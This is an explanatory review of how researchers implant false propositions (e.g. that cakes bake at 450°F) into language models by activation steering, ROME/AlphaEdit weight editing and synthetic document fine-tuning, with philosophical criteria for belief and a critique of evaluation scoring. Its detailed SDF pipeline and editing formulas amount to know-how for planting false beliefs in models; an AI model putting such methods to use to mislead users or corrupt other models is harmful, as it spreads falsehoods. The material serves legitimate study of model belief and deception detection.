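# Criteria for belief depth in language models: steering, fine-tuning and editing compared

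## What it would mean for a language model to believe something

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns a large amount of factual information from its training text, and researchers have developed several ways to change individual pieces of that information. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state while the model runs. Weight editing overwrites one stored association in the model's parameters. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains the model further on many generated documents that treat a proposition as true. The simplest alternative is to state the proposition in the prompt, and this often serves as the baseline. All of these methods can make a model assert something false, but whether the model then believes it depends on what counts as belief.

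The implanted proposition is the claim that researchers try to instil, and the reference fact is the true claim that the implanted proposition should replace. In *Believe It or Not*, for example, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hold that cakes bake at 450°F. The reference fact is that they bake at 350°F.

People implant beliefs in models for practical reasons. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) mentions keeping models up to date, removing sensitive information and correcting single mistakes. Slocum and colleagues think that controlling a model's factual beliefs could help with safety. Implanted beliefs could also be used to test lie detectors for AI. If a model firmly believed a known falsehood and then denied it, researchers would have a clear example of a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating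 a Deception Detector for AIs*, at first hoped to build test cases this way, but concluded that researchers can't assume the model holds the implanted belief, because checking for it is as hard as checking for any other belief.

### Tokens, activations, weights and probes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Each layer adds its results to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. The numbers produced during this computation are the model's activations, and they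 change with every input. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they change only when someone trains or edits the model. From the final vector at the last position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "Bake the cake at", a good model gives "350" a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

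Training sets the weights in two phases. In pretraining, developers feed the model the beginnings of passages from a very large body of text and adjust the weights slightly each time to make the token that came next more probable. The 350°F figure enters the weights this way, as a by-product of predicting recipes. Fine-tuning is any training after that. To make a chat assistant, for instance, developers collect ratings of alternative answers and train the model to favour the ones people prefer.

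A linear probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes activations as its input. Researchers record the activation vector *h* for many true and many false statements, and then fit a vector *w* and a constant *b* so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *w* marks a direction in the space of activations along which the two groups separate. A probe fitted to this task is a truth probe. It never receives the text itself, so it can succeed only if the activations carry information that separates the two lists. That information need not be truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took truth probes that scored above 80% on common facts and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

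### Asserting, assigning probability and believing

A model asserts the implanted proposition when it answers "Cakes bake at 450°F". A model can also produce that sentence because it is continuing a comic story, obeying an instruction or copying a bad recipe from its prompt, so an assertion alone is weak evidence that the model believes the proposition.

The probability of "450" after "Bake the cake at" is more informative than a single output, but it describes only one context and can change with the wording. Another difficulty, which Hase and colleagues point out, is that a model can express confidence in two ways. It could give the answer "350°F" a probability of 80%, or it could give a probability near 100% to the sentence "350°F, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that changes the probability of the answer may not change the confidence the model states in words. Nobody yet knows which of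 the two, if either, reflects the model's credence, the philosophers' term for a degree of belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the time. A cook who believes that cakes bake at 450°F sets the oven to that temperature, buys baking tins that can withstand it and suspects a misprint when a recipe gives 350°F. Philosophers disagree about what makes these responses part of one belief, and the disagreement carries over to the criteria for language models.

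### Belief as prediction, as disposition and as representation

Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and certain desires. He called this strategy the intentional stance. Smith and colleagues apply it to language models, describing beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets us guess the third. Suppose a model has been implanted with the proposition that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and it sets the cake programme to that temperature when writing control code for a smart oven. We can predict this well by assuming that the model believes the proposition and aims to write useful code. On this account, the central criterion for belief is therefore whether the model acts on the proposition.

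The stance is harder to apply to models than to animals. Observers know roughly what a hungry dog wants, so they can infer what it believes from its actions. With a model, they are uncertain about both its desires and its beliefs. In plain conversation, a model's actions are also not clearly distinct from its statements, so observers can't check what it says against what it does. And a small change in the prompt can alter what a model appears to believe or cause it to role-play.

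These obstacles have not kept researchers from testing the predictive idea. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently framed questions to models about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The analysis allowed only one hidden number per case, a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1, to account for all the answers. For yes-or-no decisions the rule was

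logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). A higher *z* can only make "yes" more likely, which keeps the hidden number interpretable as a belief. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and weaker models scored much lower. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for capable models in such decisions. It does not settle the status of an implanted proposition, since nobody had implanted anything in these models.

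Dispositional accounts identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists typical ones, such as assenting to the proposition, showing surprise if it turns out false, accepting what follows from it, and relying on it when carrying out plans. One standard objection is that people with the same belief behave differently if their desires differ. Someone who likes getting wet, for example, leaves the umbrella at home despite believing it will rain. Another is that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour, like the private opinion of a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong.

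In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel answers such objections with a longer list of dispositions, including those to have conscious experiences and to draw inferences, all of which hold only "other things being equal". Because nobody can say with confidence whether an AI system is conscious, Schwitzgebel offers a substitute, "belief*", that leaves out experience. To have belief* in a proposition, a language model must, among other things, consistently output the proposition when asked directly and frequently output it when it bears on another question. Drawing consequences is therefore part of having the belief. Withstanding challenge is too, because the dispositions must hold robustly across a wide variety of situations.

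A pattern of tendencies can also be incomplete. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely avow that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they were not. He argues that it is not quite right either to say or to deny that such a person believes in equality, and that we should instead describe the person's dispositions in finer detail. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, adds that fully believing something requires living by it as well as endorsing it. A model that answers "450°F" to a direct question and then writes 350°F into a recipe page would be an in-between case, and a list of the tests it passes and fails would be more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether it believes the claim.

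On representational accounts, to believe that cakes bake at 450°F is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right role. The representation must be available for inference and planning, not just stored. In Jerry Fodor's version, it is a sentence in a language of thought, which philosophers describe as being in the "belief box". On these accounts, the most important criterion is how closely a claim's internal representation resembles those of known facts. Smith and colleagues think an explicit representation might be sufficient for belief, but disagree that it is necessary.

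Representationalists disagree about whether beliefs resemble sentences or maps, and the answer matters for implanting beliefs. If beliefs resemble sentences, replacing 350 with 450 in one of them changes nothing else until the believer infers the consequences. If they resemble maps, one change alters many relations at once, as moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every town. A method that rewrote one sentence-like belief would presumably produce the new answer to the direct question but the old answers to related questions.

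### Standards for an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein make the representational idea testable. They look inside the model because researchers can inspect and alter its activations, whereas its behaviour is poor evidence, since paying a model can't motivate it to bet honestly. They propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards.

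Accuracy requires that the representation track the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer. An implanted falsehood does not violate this standard, which concerns the representation's overall accuracy on settled facts. Researchers need to establish that accuracy first, because only a decoder that works on known truths can show that a model also represents a falsehood as true. Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to respect logic, at least approximately, and to stay the same when statements are reworded. If the activations mark both "cakes bake at 450°F" and "the right oven temperature for a cake is 350°F" as true, the model has no single view. A decoder can meet both standards while tracking a property other than truth, such as "most Westerners believe it", which can coincide with truth on easy test questions and obey much the same logic.

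Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, from city locations to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call this standard pragmatic, since a representation that needed a new decoder for every topic would be of little use. They acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the truth direction differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

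The last standard, use, requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and see whether the model now recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain. This is a form of activation steering. It can show that a representation influences behaviour, but that alone does not show that the model has acquired a belief.

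Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to set a standard for how beliefs should change while training alters the weights. Implanting a proposition by fine-tuning is such a change, so the standard has to come from the theory of belief revision.

### What should follow from a new belief

Belief revision is the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Hase and colleagues describe twelve problems with applying it to language models. One is that a new proposition usually fits many possible worlds and does not determine which of them is the actual one. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If cakes bake at 450°F, they might need less time in the oven, or the batter might be wetter, or every printed recipe might be wrong.

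An agent's prior beliefs also affect what it should conclude, and Hase and colleagues knew of no work on model editing that had checked a model's background beliefs. A bare edit gives no source or supporting evidence, although a sensible person told that cakes bake at 450°F would want to know who says so. Deciding what to conclude gets harder as the edited fact becomes more important. If the moon were made of cheese, it would be unclear whether the Apollo astronauts had brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

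Revision theory makes drawing consequences central, but it often doesn't determine which consequences are correct. Slocum and colleagues reduce this problem by writing a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the implanted proposition is true. The context specifies some of the consequences in advance, but those can no longer test the model's inference.

The same theory implies two more requirements. Beliefs that do not depend on the new proposition should not change. And because background beliefs shape how an agent interprets evidence, a proposition that the model really believes should influence what it learns later.

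### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth, rather than belief itself, as how much an implanted proposition behaves like a fact the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They measure it through three properties. Generality is whether the model uses the proposition both when it reasons about consequences and when it acts. For a proposition about baking, the model might write a recipe for a web page, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Robustness is how well the belief withstands scrutiny and argument. The third property is how similar the model's internal representations of the proposition are to those of true statements. These properties don't include whether implanting the proposition leaves unrelated beliefs intact or how it influences later learning.

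The behavioural tests make the comparison indirectly. A second model judges whether each answer fits the implanted proposition or the reference fact, and the belief rate is the share of scored answers that fit the implanted proposition. The unaltered model provides the baseline.

A comparative definition avoids the dispute over whether language models really believe anything. It counts an implanted proposition as deep if it puts the model in the same kind of state as an ordinary fact does, such as Paris being in France, whatever that state is. Researchers don't have to show that the model is conscious, or that its beliefs are perfectly coherent, since its beliefs about ordinary facts may not be coherent either.

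The definition assumes that pretrained facts are a suitable yardstick, but they are less stable than one might expect. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with models about five well-established facts, among them that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. They used social pressure and general doubts about what a model can know, and offered no evidence against the facts. Every model in their October 2025 group eventually endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement, typically within three to eight turns. The successors they tested in February 2026 resisted longer, and some no longer yielded to appeals to friendship, but sceptical arguments still succeeded eventually. A model counted as having given way if it did so in at least one of five runs, so the experiment shows that models can abandon such facts but not how often they do. An implanted proposition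 that a model abandons in a long sceptical dialogue may therefore be behaving just like a pretrained fact, and finding out requires applying the same pressure to both.

Pretrained facts also differ from one another. Sokol and colleagues distinguish certainty, how strongly one holds a proposition, from centrality, how much else would have to change if it were false. The baking temperature of cakes is fairly certain but peripheral, while arithmetic is central to all quantitative reasoning. A fair comparison would therefore match the implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F with a pretrained fact that is also peripheral. Such comparisons also assume that any difference between implanted and ordinary facts reflects a difference in belief. Slocum and colleagues themselves warn against assuming this for internal representations, since a probe may be detecting traces of the training documents.

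### Belief-like tendencies and degrees of depth

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still reject the word "belief". On a moderate version of this view, a language model has only a collection of belief-like tendencies. Its answers vary with context, and no single state lies behind them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the stronger position that, because developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have would be about statistical correlations between tokens and not about things like cakes.

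Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar argument by distinguishing the goal of a process from the means of reaching it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it has produced animals that track the truth in some domains. Likewise, a system may predict text about baking better if it represents facts about baking. Their reply allows that a language model could represent facts in this way, but it doesn't show that any particular model does.

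The moderate view needs less of an answer, because it is compatible with depth being a matter of degree. Tendencies can be few and isolated, or numerous and mutually supporting. A model that says "450°F" only in reply to a direct question shows little depth. One that also programs the oven, revises the maintenance budget and keeps its position in an argument shows much more, even if a sceptic prefers to call the result a bundle of tendencies. Schwitzgebel's in-between cases and the graded standards of Herrmann and Levinstein both allow for such degrees. The moderate sceptic does rule out inferring the whole pattern of tendencies from one test.

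It is harder to say whose belief it is. Hase and colleagues discuss the proposal that a language model simulates the people who wrote its training text, so that beliefs belong only to the characters it is simulating at the moment. Training a model to answer truthfully and consistently counteracts this to an unknown extent. Smolin and Wilder studied two models that reasoned in writing before they answered, and found that about half of the variation in a model's probability estimates for the same case was associated with the reasoning it had just written. Some of what looks like belief is therefore specific to a single conversation, and some is in the weights that all conversations share. A proposition in the prompt can at most be a belief within that conversation, and a steering vector works only while someone keeps adding it. Facts from pretraining are in the weights, so using them as the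 standard of comparison requires a persistence that prompting and steering, by design, cannot achieve.

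## How steering, weight editing and synthetic documents alter a model

Of the three methods, only weight editing and SDF change a model's weights. Weight editing computes the change by solving an equation for one stored association, whereas SDF produces it through training. The claim that cakes bake at 450°F can serve as the example for all three methods.

### Adding a vector to the activations

To steer a model, researchers choose a layer, intercept the activation vector *h* there and replace it with

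h + αv,

where *v* is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength of the intervention. The remaining layers process the altered vector as they would any other. Suppose someone asks how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake, and *v* makes "450" more probable. At α = 0 the model answers 350°F. As α rises, 450°F overtakes it, and if α is far too large, the added vector swamps the rest of the activation and the text becomes incoherent.

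The difficult part is finding *v*. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, compare three ways of doing it. The simplest is to take a difference of means. For the cake claim, researchers could record *h* on many texts in which cakes bake at 450°F and on matching texts in which they bake at 350°F, and then compute

v = (mean of h on the 450°F texts) − (mean of h on the 350°F texts).

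The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as the topic of ovens, but keeps any systematic difference between them, including the presence of the characters "450". The resulting vector might therefore represent the claim, or only a tendency to write that number.

The steering vector can also be the weight vector *w* of a linear probe fitted to separate the two sets. Adding α*w* to the activations raises the sum inside the probe's σ function by α‖w‖², so the probe's output rises automatically. A higher reading from the same probe at the same layer is therefore not evidence that steering has worked.

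Direct optimisation needs no recorded examples. Researchers freeze the model's weights, choose the answer they want, and adjust *v* step by step to reduce

−log p("450°F" | question, with v added to h).

This finds a vector that produces the answer, but it gives no assurance about how the vector does so.

The three procedures can give quite different vectors, and a vector that marks a property does not necessarily control it. Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle and looked for directions that indicated whether its reasoning was on the right track. By the end of a solution, linear probes could distinguish traces that ended in a correct answer from those that did not, with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet none of the vectors, including those from direct optimisation, consistently improved the model's reasoning,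 though this was one very small model on one task. There is contrary evidence for factual statements. According to *what happens when you train models on false facts*, earlier experiments by Marks and colleagues showed that shifting activations along a truth direction changes which statements a model judges to be true.

A general truth direction is poorly suited to implanting a single claim, such as the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Researchers derive the direction from true and false statements about many subjects, so adding it while the model reads about cakes pushes every statement in that context towards "true", including the statement that cakes bake at 350°F. To implant only the 450°F claim, they would need a vector specific to it.

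### A weight matrix as a store of facts

Weight editing is based on a hypothesis about where a model stores facts. The small neural network in each layer contains two matrices. The first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming vector into an intermediate vector *k*. The second matrix, *W*, turns *k* into an output *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats *W* as a key-value store. The key *k* encodes a subject, such as cake baking, and the value *Wk* encodes information about it, such as a temperature of 350°F. A single matrix can store many such pairs, as long as multiplying each key by *W* gives approximately the right value.

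To locate these stores, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less probable. They repeated the noisy run, restoring one recorded activation at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the small neural networks in the middle layers and little from attention, so they chose to edit those networks.

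Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces one value in the store. It first computes a key *k*\* for the subject by averaging the intermediate vector at the subject's last token over 50 short random lead-ins. It then searches for a new value *m*\*, an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, so that the subject does not turn into something else. This search closely resembles the direct optimisation of a steering vector. The difference is that ROME then writes the result into the weights, where the subject's own key will retrieve it without further intervention:

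Ŵ = W + (m\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying the new matrix Ŵ by *k*\* gives exactly *m*\*. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the directions in which keys usually lie, and multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller along the most common ones. For any other key *k*, the output changes by a multiple of the same vector, r = m\* − Wk\*. Only the multiple varies between keys, and it depends on how closely *k* resembles *k*\*.

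Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false claims that they built. In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more probable than the old one for practically all edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits sometimes affected text well beyond the edited sentence. After they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. But the main scores only require the new answer to be more probable than the old one, and a model could meet that requirement without using the new claim for anything.

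ROME edits only one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Meng and colleagues say they did not investigate numerical knowledge, so their results give no direct reason to expect that ROME can change 350 to 450 in the cake example as readily as it changes one city to another.

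### AlphaEdit's protection of other facts

MEMIT, a later method, extended ROME to thousands of facts, but each batch of edits also unintentionally changed other knowledge, and the damage accumulated. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by restricting edits to directions that the model does not use for the protected facts.

Their method collects the keys of facts to be preserved as the columns of a matrix *K*₀, usually from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. It then computes a projection matrix *P* that removes from any vector the part lying along those keys, so that PK₀ = 0. If Δ is the change that an edit would make to *W*, AlphaEdit applies ΔP instead, and the preserved keys retrieve the same values as before:

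(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.

To obtain *P*, Fang and colleagues decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the preserved keys lies along it. They take the directions with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix Û and set *P* = ÛÛᵀ. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in real models. They therefore treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, so the protection is very good but not perfect.

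The remaining step is to choose the best change that *P* allows. Let *K*₁ hold the keys of the facts to edit, let *R* hold the required changes to their values, and let *K*ₚ hold the keys of earlier edits. The final update is

Δ\* = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The term with *K*ₚ limits interference with earlier edits, and the identity matrix *I* comes from a regularising term that keeps the change small. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On paraphrases, the figures were 94.2% and 64.7%.

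Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores on that model. They also found that the guarantee is narrower than it may appear. The share of related but unedited facts that passed their test fell from 89.5% to 69.0% in the reproduction, and Fang and colleagues had reported a similar fall. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the guarantee covers only the keys in *K*₀ and their combinations, so a related subject with a different key can still receive part of the change. The guarantee also depends on the method finding the right key for the subject. On newer model families, AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven, and performance deteriorated after about 5,000 successive edits.

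The discrepancy that matters most for belief is in CounterFact's consistency score, which compares text that the model writes freely about the subject with reference texts that fit the new answer. Fang and colleagues reported that editing raised this score from 24.1 to 32.4 in Llama 3, whereas Suresh and Hariharan measured 3.6 before editing and 3.4 afterwards. Suresh and Hariharan could not find the cause, but the different starting values suggest that the two groups were not computing exactly the same score. Until someone resolves this, the high scores for choosing the new answer are much better established than any effect on what the edited model writes freely.

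### An illustration in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show what the projection preserves and what it loses. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Let the preserved fact have the key (1, 0) and the fact to be edited, the baking temperature, have the key (0.6, 0.8). The edit must change the value for the second key by *r*. Since *P* removes everything along the preserved key, it turns any vector (x, y) into (0, y), and the edited key becomes (0, 0.8). Leaving out earlier edits and the regularising term, the smallest permitted update that gives the edited key its full change is

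ΔP = r(0, 0.8)/0.64 = r(0, 1.25).

The change for any other key is then 1.25*r* times its second coordinate. For a paraphrase of the baking question with the key (0.8, 0.6), the change is 0.75*r*. An implication of the new claim, perhaps about how quickly bakery ovens wear out, would get no change if its key were (1, 0). For comparison, the table includes a ROME-style edit without the projection, with *C* set to the identity matrix for simplicity.

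| Input | Key | Change without projection | Change with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | (0.6, 0.8) | r | r |
| Paraphrase | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96r | 0.75r |
| Preserved fact | (1, 0) | 0.6r | 0 |
| Implication | (1, 0) | 0.6r | 0 |

The projection protects the preserved fact and weakens the edit's effect on the paraphrase. It also prevents the edit from reaching the implication, because the calculation uses only the keys and doesn't account for which facts should change. Including the regularising term would shrink all the changes in the last column by the same factor.

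The unprojected edit does not produce the implication either. It adds 0.6*r* to a question about ovens wearing out, but *r* favours "450" as a temperature, and the right answer might be a number of years. An edited model could still reach the implication if it first writes that cakes bake at 450°F, because it can then reason from that sentence as it would from any other in its context. In that case the model infers the consequence by ordinary reasoning from a premise the edit supplied.

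### Writing the synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts from text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the pipeline in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025). The pipeline largely followed procedures from two earlier projects and added a revision step. Slocum and colleagues based their version on it.

The researchers first write the universe context. For the cake example, it describes a world in which professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. From this description they extract a list of key facts. For each key fact, a language model then works through four steps:

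1. It lists types of document that might naturally mention the fact, which for baking could include a cookery-school handbook or an oven manual.
2. It turns each type into several specific ideas, such as a handbook chapter on why sponge cakes fail to rise.
3. It writes a number of documents for each idea.
4. It criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

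Wang and colleagues at first found that the revision step increased belief substantially, but they added a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it, and revision had been removing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but more modestly. Slocum and colleagues later found a compatible result when they had a model revise poor documents with different aims. Making the documents agree with the universe context and state its content more directly helped a lot, while making them more realistic mattered much less. A second round of revision did not help further.

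Implanting a fact with synthetic documents takes much more text than a weight edit. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, for a single fact. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, cost about $80 per fact. Models typically started to give the implanted answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### Training on the documents

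The training step has the same objective as pretraining. It reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ cₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *c*ₜ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. Suppose a document contains the words "preheat the oven to 450°F" and the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01. That token contributes −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.1.

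Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document and set *c*ₜ to 0 for the tag, so the model reads it but does not learn to produce it. They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents. Both measures are meant to keep the trained model from bringing up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations.

SDF changes the weights in whatever way makes handbook chapters, manuals and news stories about hot ovens all more predictable. Unlike a weight edit, it does not specify which matrix should change, what the key for cake baking is, or even that there is a single association to replace. Although a model could in principle memorise each document separately, representing the temperature once and making it available in many contexts would reduce the loss on all of them together. This gives some reason to expect SDF to generalise further than an edit. The training documents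 resemble web pages, while the tests are mostly questions to a chat assistant, so an assistant that answers "450°F" has already generalised from one format to another.

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on generated conversations in which a user asks about baking and an assistant gives the false advice. This worked as well as training on documents when the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation, and less well when it learned to predict only the assistant's side.

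Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so Slocum and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes the original matrix *W* and trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, and together they contain about one million numbers. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. At rank 1, *BA* is a single column multiplied by a single row, the same algebraic form as a ROME update.

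In a smaller experiment, Slocum and colleagues reduced the LoRA rank from their usual 64 to 1. The implanted belief was much weaker after one pass through the documents, but strong again after ten. So a rank-one change to a matrix can be enough for SDF. If SDF implants claims more deeply than weight editing, the rank of the update is unlikely to be the main reason. More plausible reasons are that SDF fits the update to thousands of varied texts instead of one association, and that LoRA usually alters matrices in many layers at once.

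### The comparison by Slocum and colleagues

Slocum and colleagues compared an unaltered model with versions that were prompted, edited with AlphaEdit or trained with SDF. They did not test activation steering, so any judgement of how it would have performed must rest on other experiments. In the main tests, they implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available chat model.

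The 24 implanted facts fall into four plausibility categories, based on how much they conflict with what the model has learned. The knowledge cutoff is the date the model's training data end.

| Category | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned the tariffs of April 2025 within days |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
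| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Claims in the first category contradict nothing in the training data. The model treats some of them as more likely than what really happened, because Slocum and colleagues picked surprising news events and implanted versions in which those events did not occur. The unaltered model already gives many answers that fit these claims, so a high belief rate means little unless it is compared with that baseline. The cake claim is in the egregious category and is one of the harder claims to implant, so its results should not be taken as typical.

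For the prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each fact (a system prompt is text the model receives before the conversation begins). Slocum and colleagues tried all 20 on a test called Context Comparison, in which the model reads both the false and the true description of the world and says which is more likely to be correct. They used the prompt that produced the most belief in every other test. It worked better than pasting in the universe context itself or filling the context with example conversations that assumed the false claim. Prompting is therefore a demanding baseline, and if SDF does better, careless prompting is unlikely to be the reason.

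SDF also had an advantage, because Slocum and colleagues developed their pipeline through repeated trials on Llama 3 70B. That model showed the strongest implanted beliefs of the openly available models they tested, and they can't tell whether it is unusually receptive or the pipeline had become adapted to it. Scores on two of the stricter tests were about 20% lower on some other models, so the method also works on those, but the main figures probably show it at its best.

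### Scoring the answers

Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the judge in these tests. It received the true and the false description along with the question and the model's answer, and it could also call an answer ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues discarded the ambiguous answers. If *F* answers fit the implanted proposition and *R* fit the reference fact, then

belief rate = F / (F + R).

Discarding ambiguous answers is reasonable when they contain no information, as a page of general advice on running a bakery may reveal no view about temperatures. But it can distort the result when models differ in how often they are vague. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. The first gives 30 answers that fit the implanted claim of 450°F, 10 that fit 350°F and 60 that are ambiguous, so its belief rate is 75%. The second gives 60 answers that fit 450°F and 40 that fit 350°F, so its belief rate is 60%. The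 first model scores higher, although the second relies on the implanted claim twice as often.

Refusals created the same problem when Slocum and colleagues asked open-ended questions about events after the knowledge cutoff. The unaltered model declined to answer about half the time, and the SDF model about 20% of the time. The published belief rates exclude these refusals, even though an unaltered model that says it can't know about an event is showing that it lacks the belief. The scores in this category may therefore understate how much SDF changed the model.

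The judge's instructions for scoring answers that don't mention the false claim also differ between tests. In the questions about causal implications, such an answer generally counts as fitting the reference fact. In the Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities such as a bakery's maintenance budget, an answer that mentions neither the false claim nor the reference fact counts as ambiguous and is left out of the score. If all 60 of the first imaginary model's vague answers mentioned neither, its belief rate would be 75% under the Fermi rule and 30% under the causal one. A difference in a model's scores between these two tests may therefore come from the scoring rule. Comparing methods within a single test is safer, as long as each method leaves a similar share of answers unscored.

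In the practical tasks, the judge had instructions to look for specific knowledge that the model could not have taken from the task's wording, and to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt. These rules make it harder for a model to get credit for a belief just by going along with a question.

### Whether the comparison is fair to weight editing

AlphaEdit replaces one association at a time. It needs a subject, an old answer and a new answer, as in "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F → 450°F". A universe context contains far more. The implanted cake claim also covers butter, vanilla and other ingredients, and some other claims are even more complicated.

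To adapt the narratives to AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues turned each clause of the universe context into a one-sentence claim and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite it in the required form. Many clauses fitted badly. For example, one of their claims is that a Kansas constitutional amendment on abortion passed in 2022 by 52% to 48%. If the sentence says only that "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%", the model can't tell which amendment it means or connect it with the other edits. Adding the year, state and topic identifies the amendment but puts more text before the end of the subject. AlphaEdit takes its key from the activations at the subject's last token, which also contain information about everything earlier in the sentence. The longer the lead-in, the less the key represents the subject itself, and the less likely a differently worded question is to produce a similar key.

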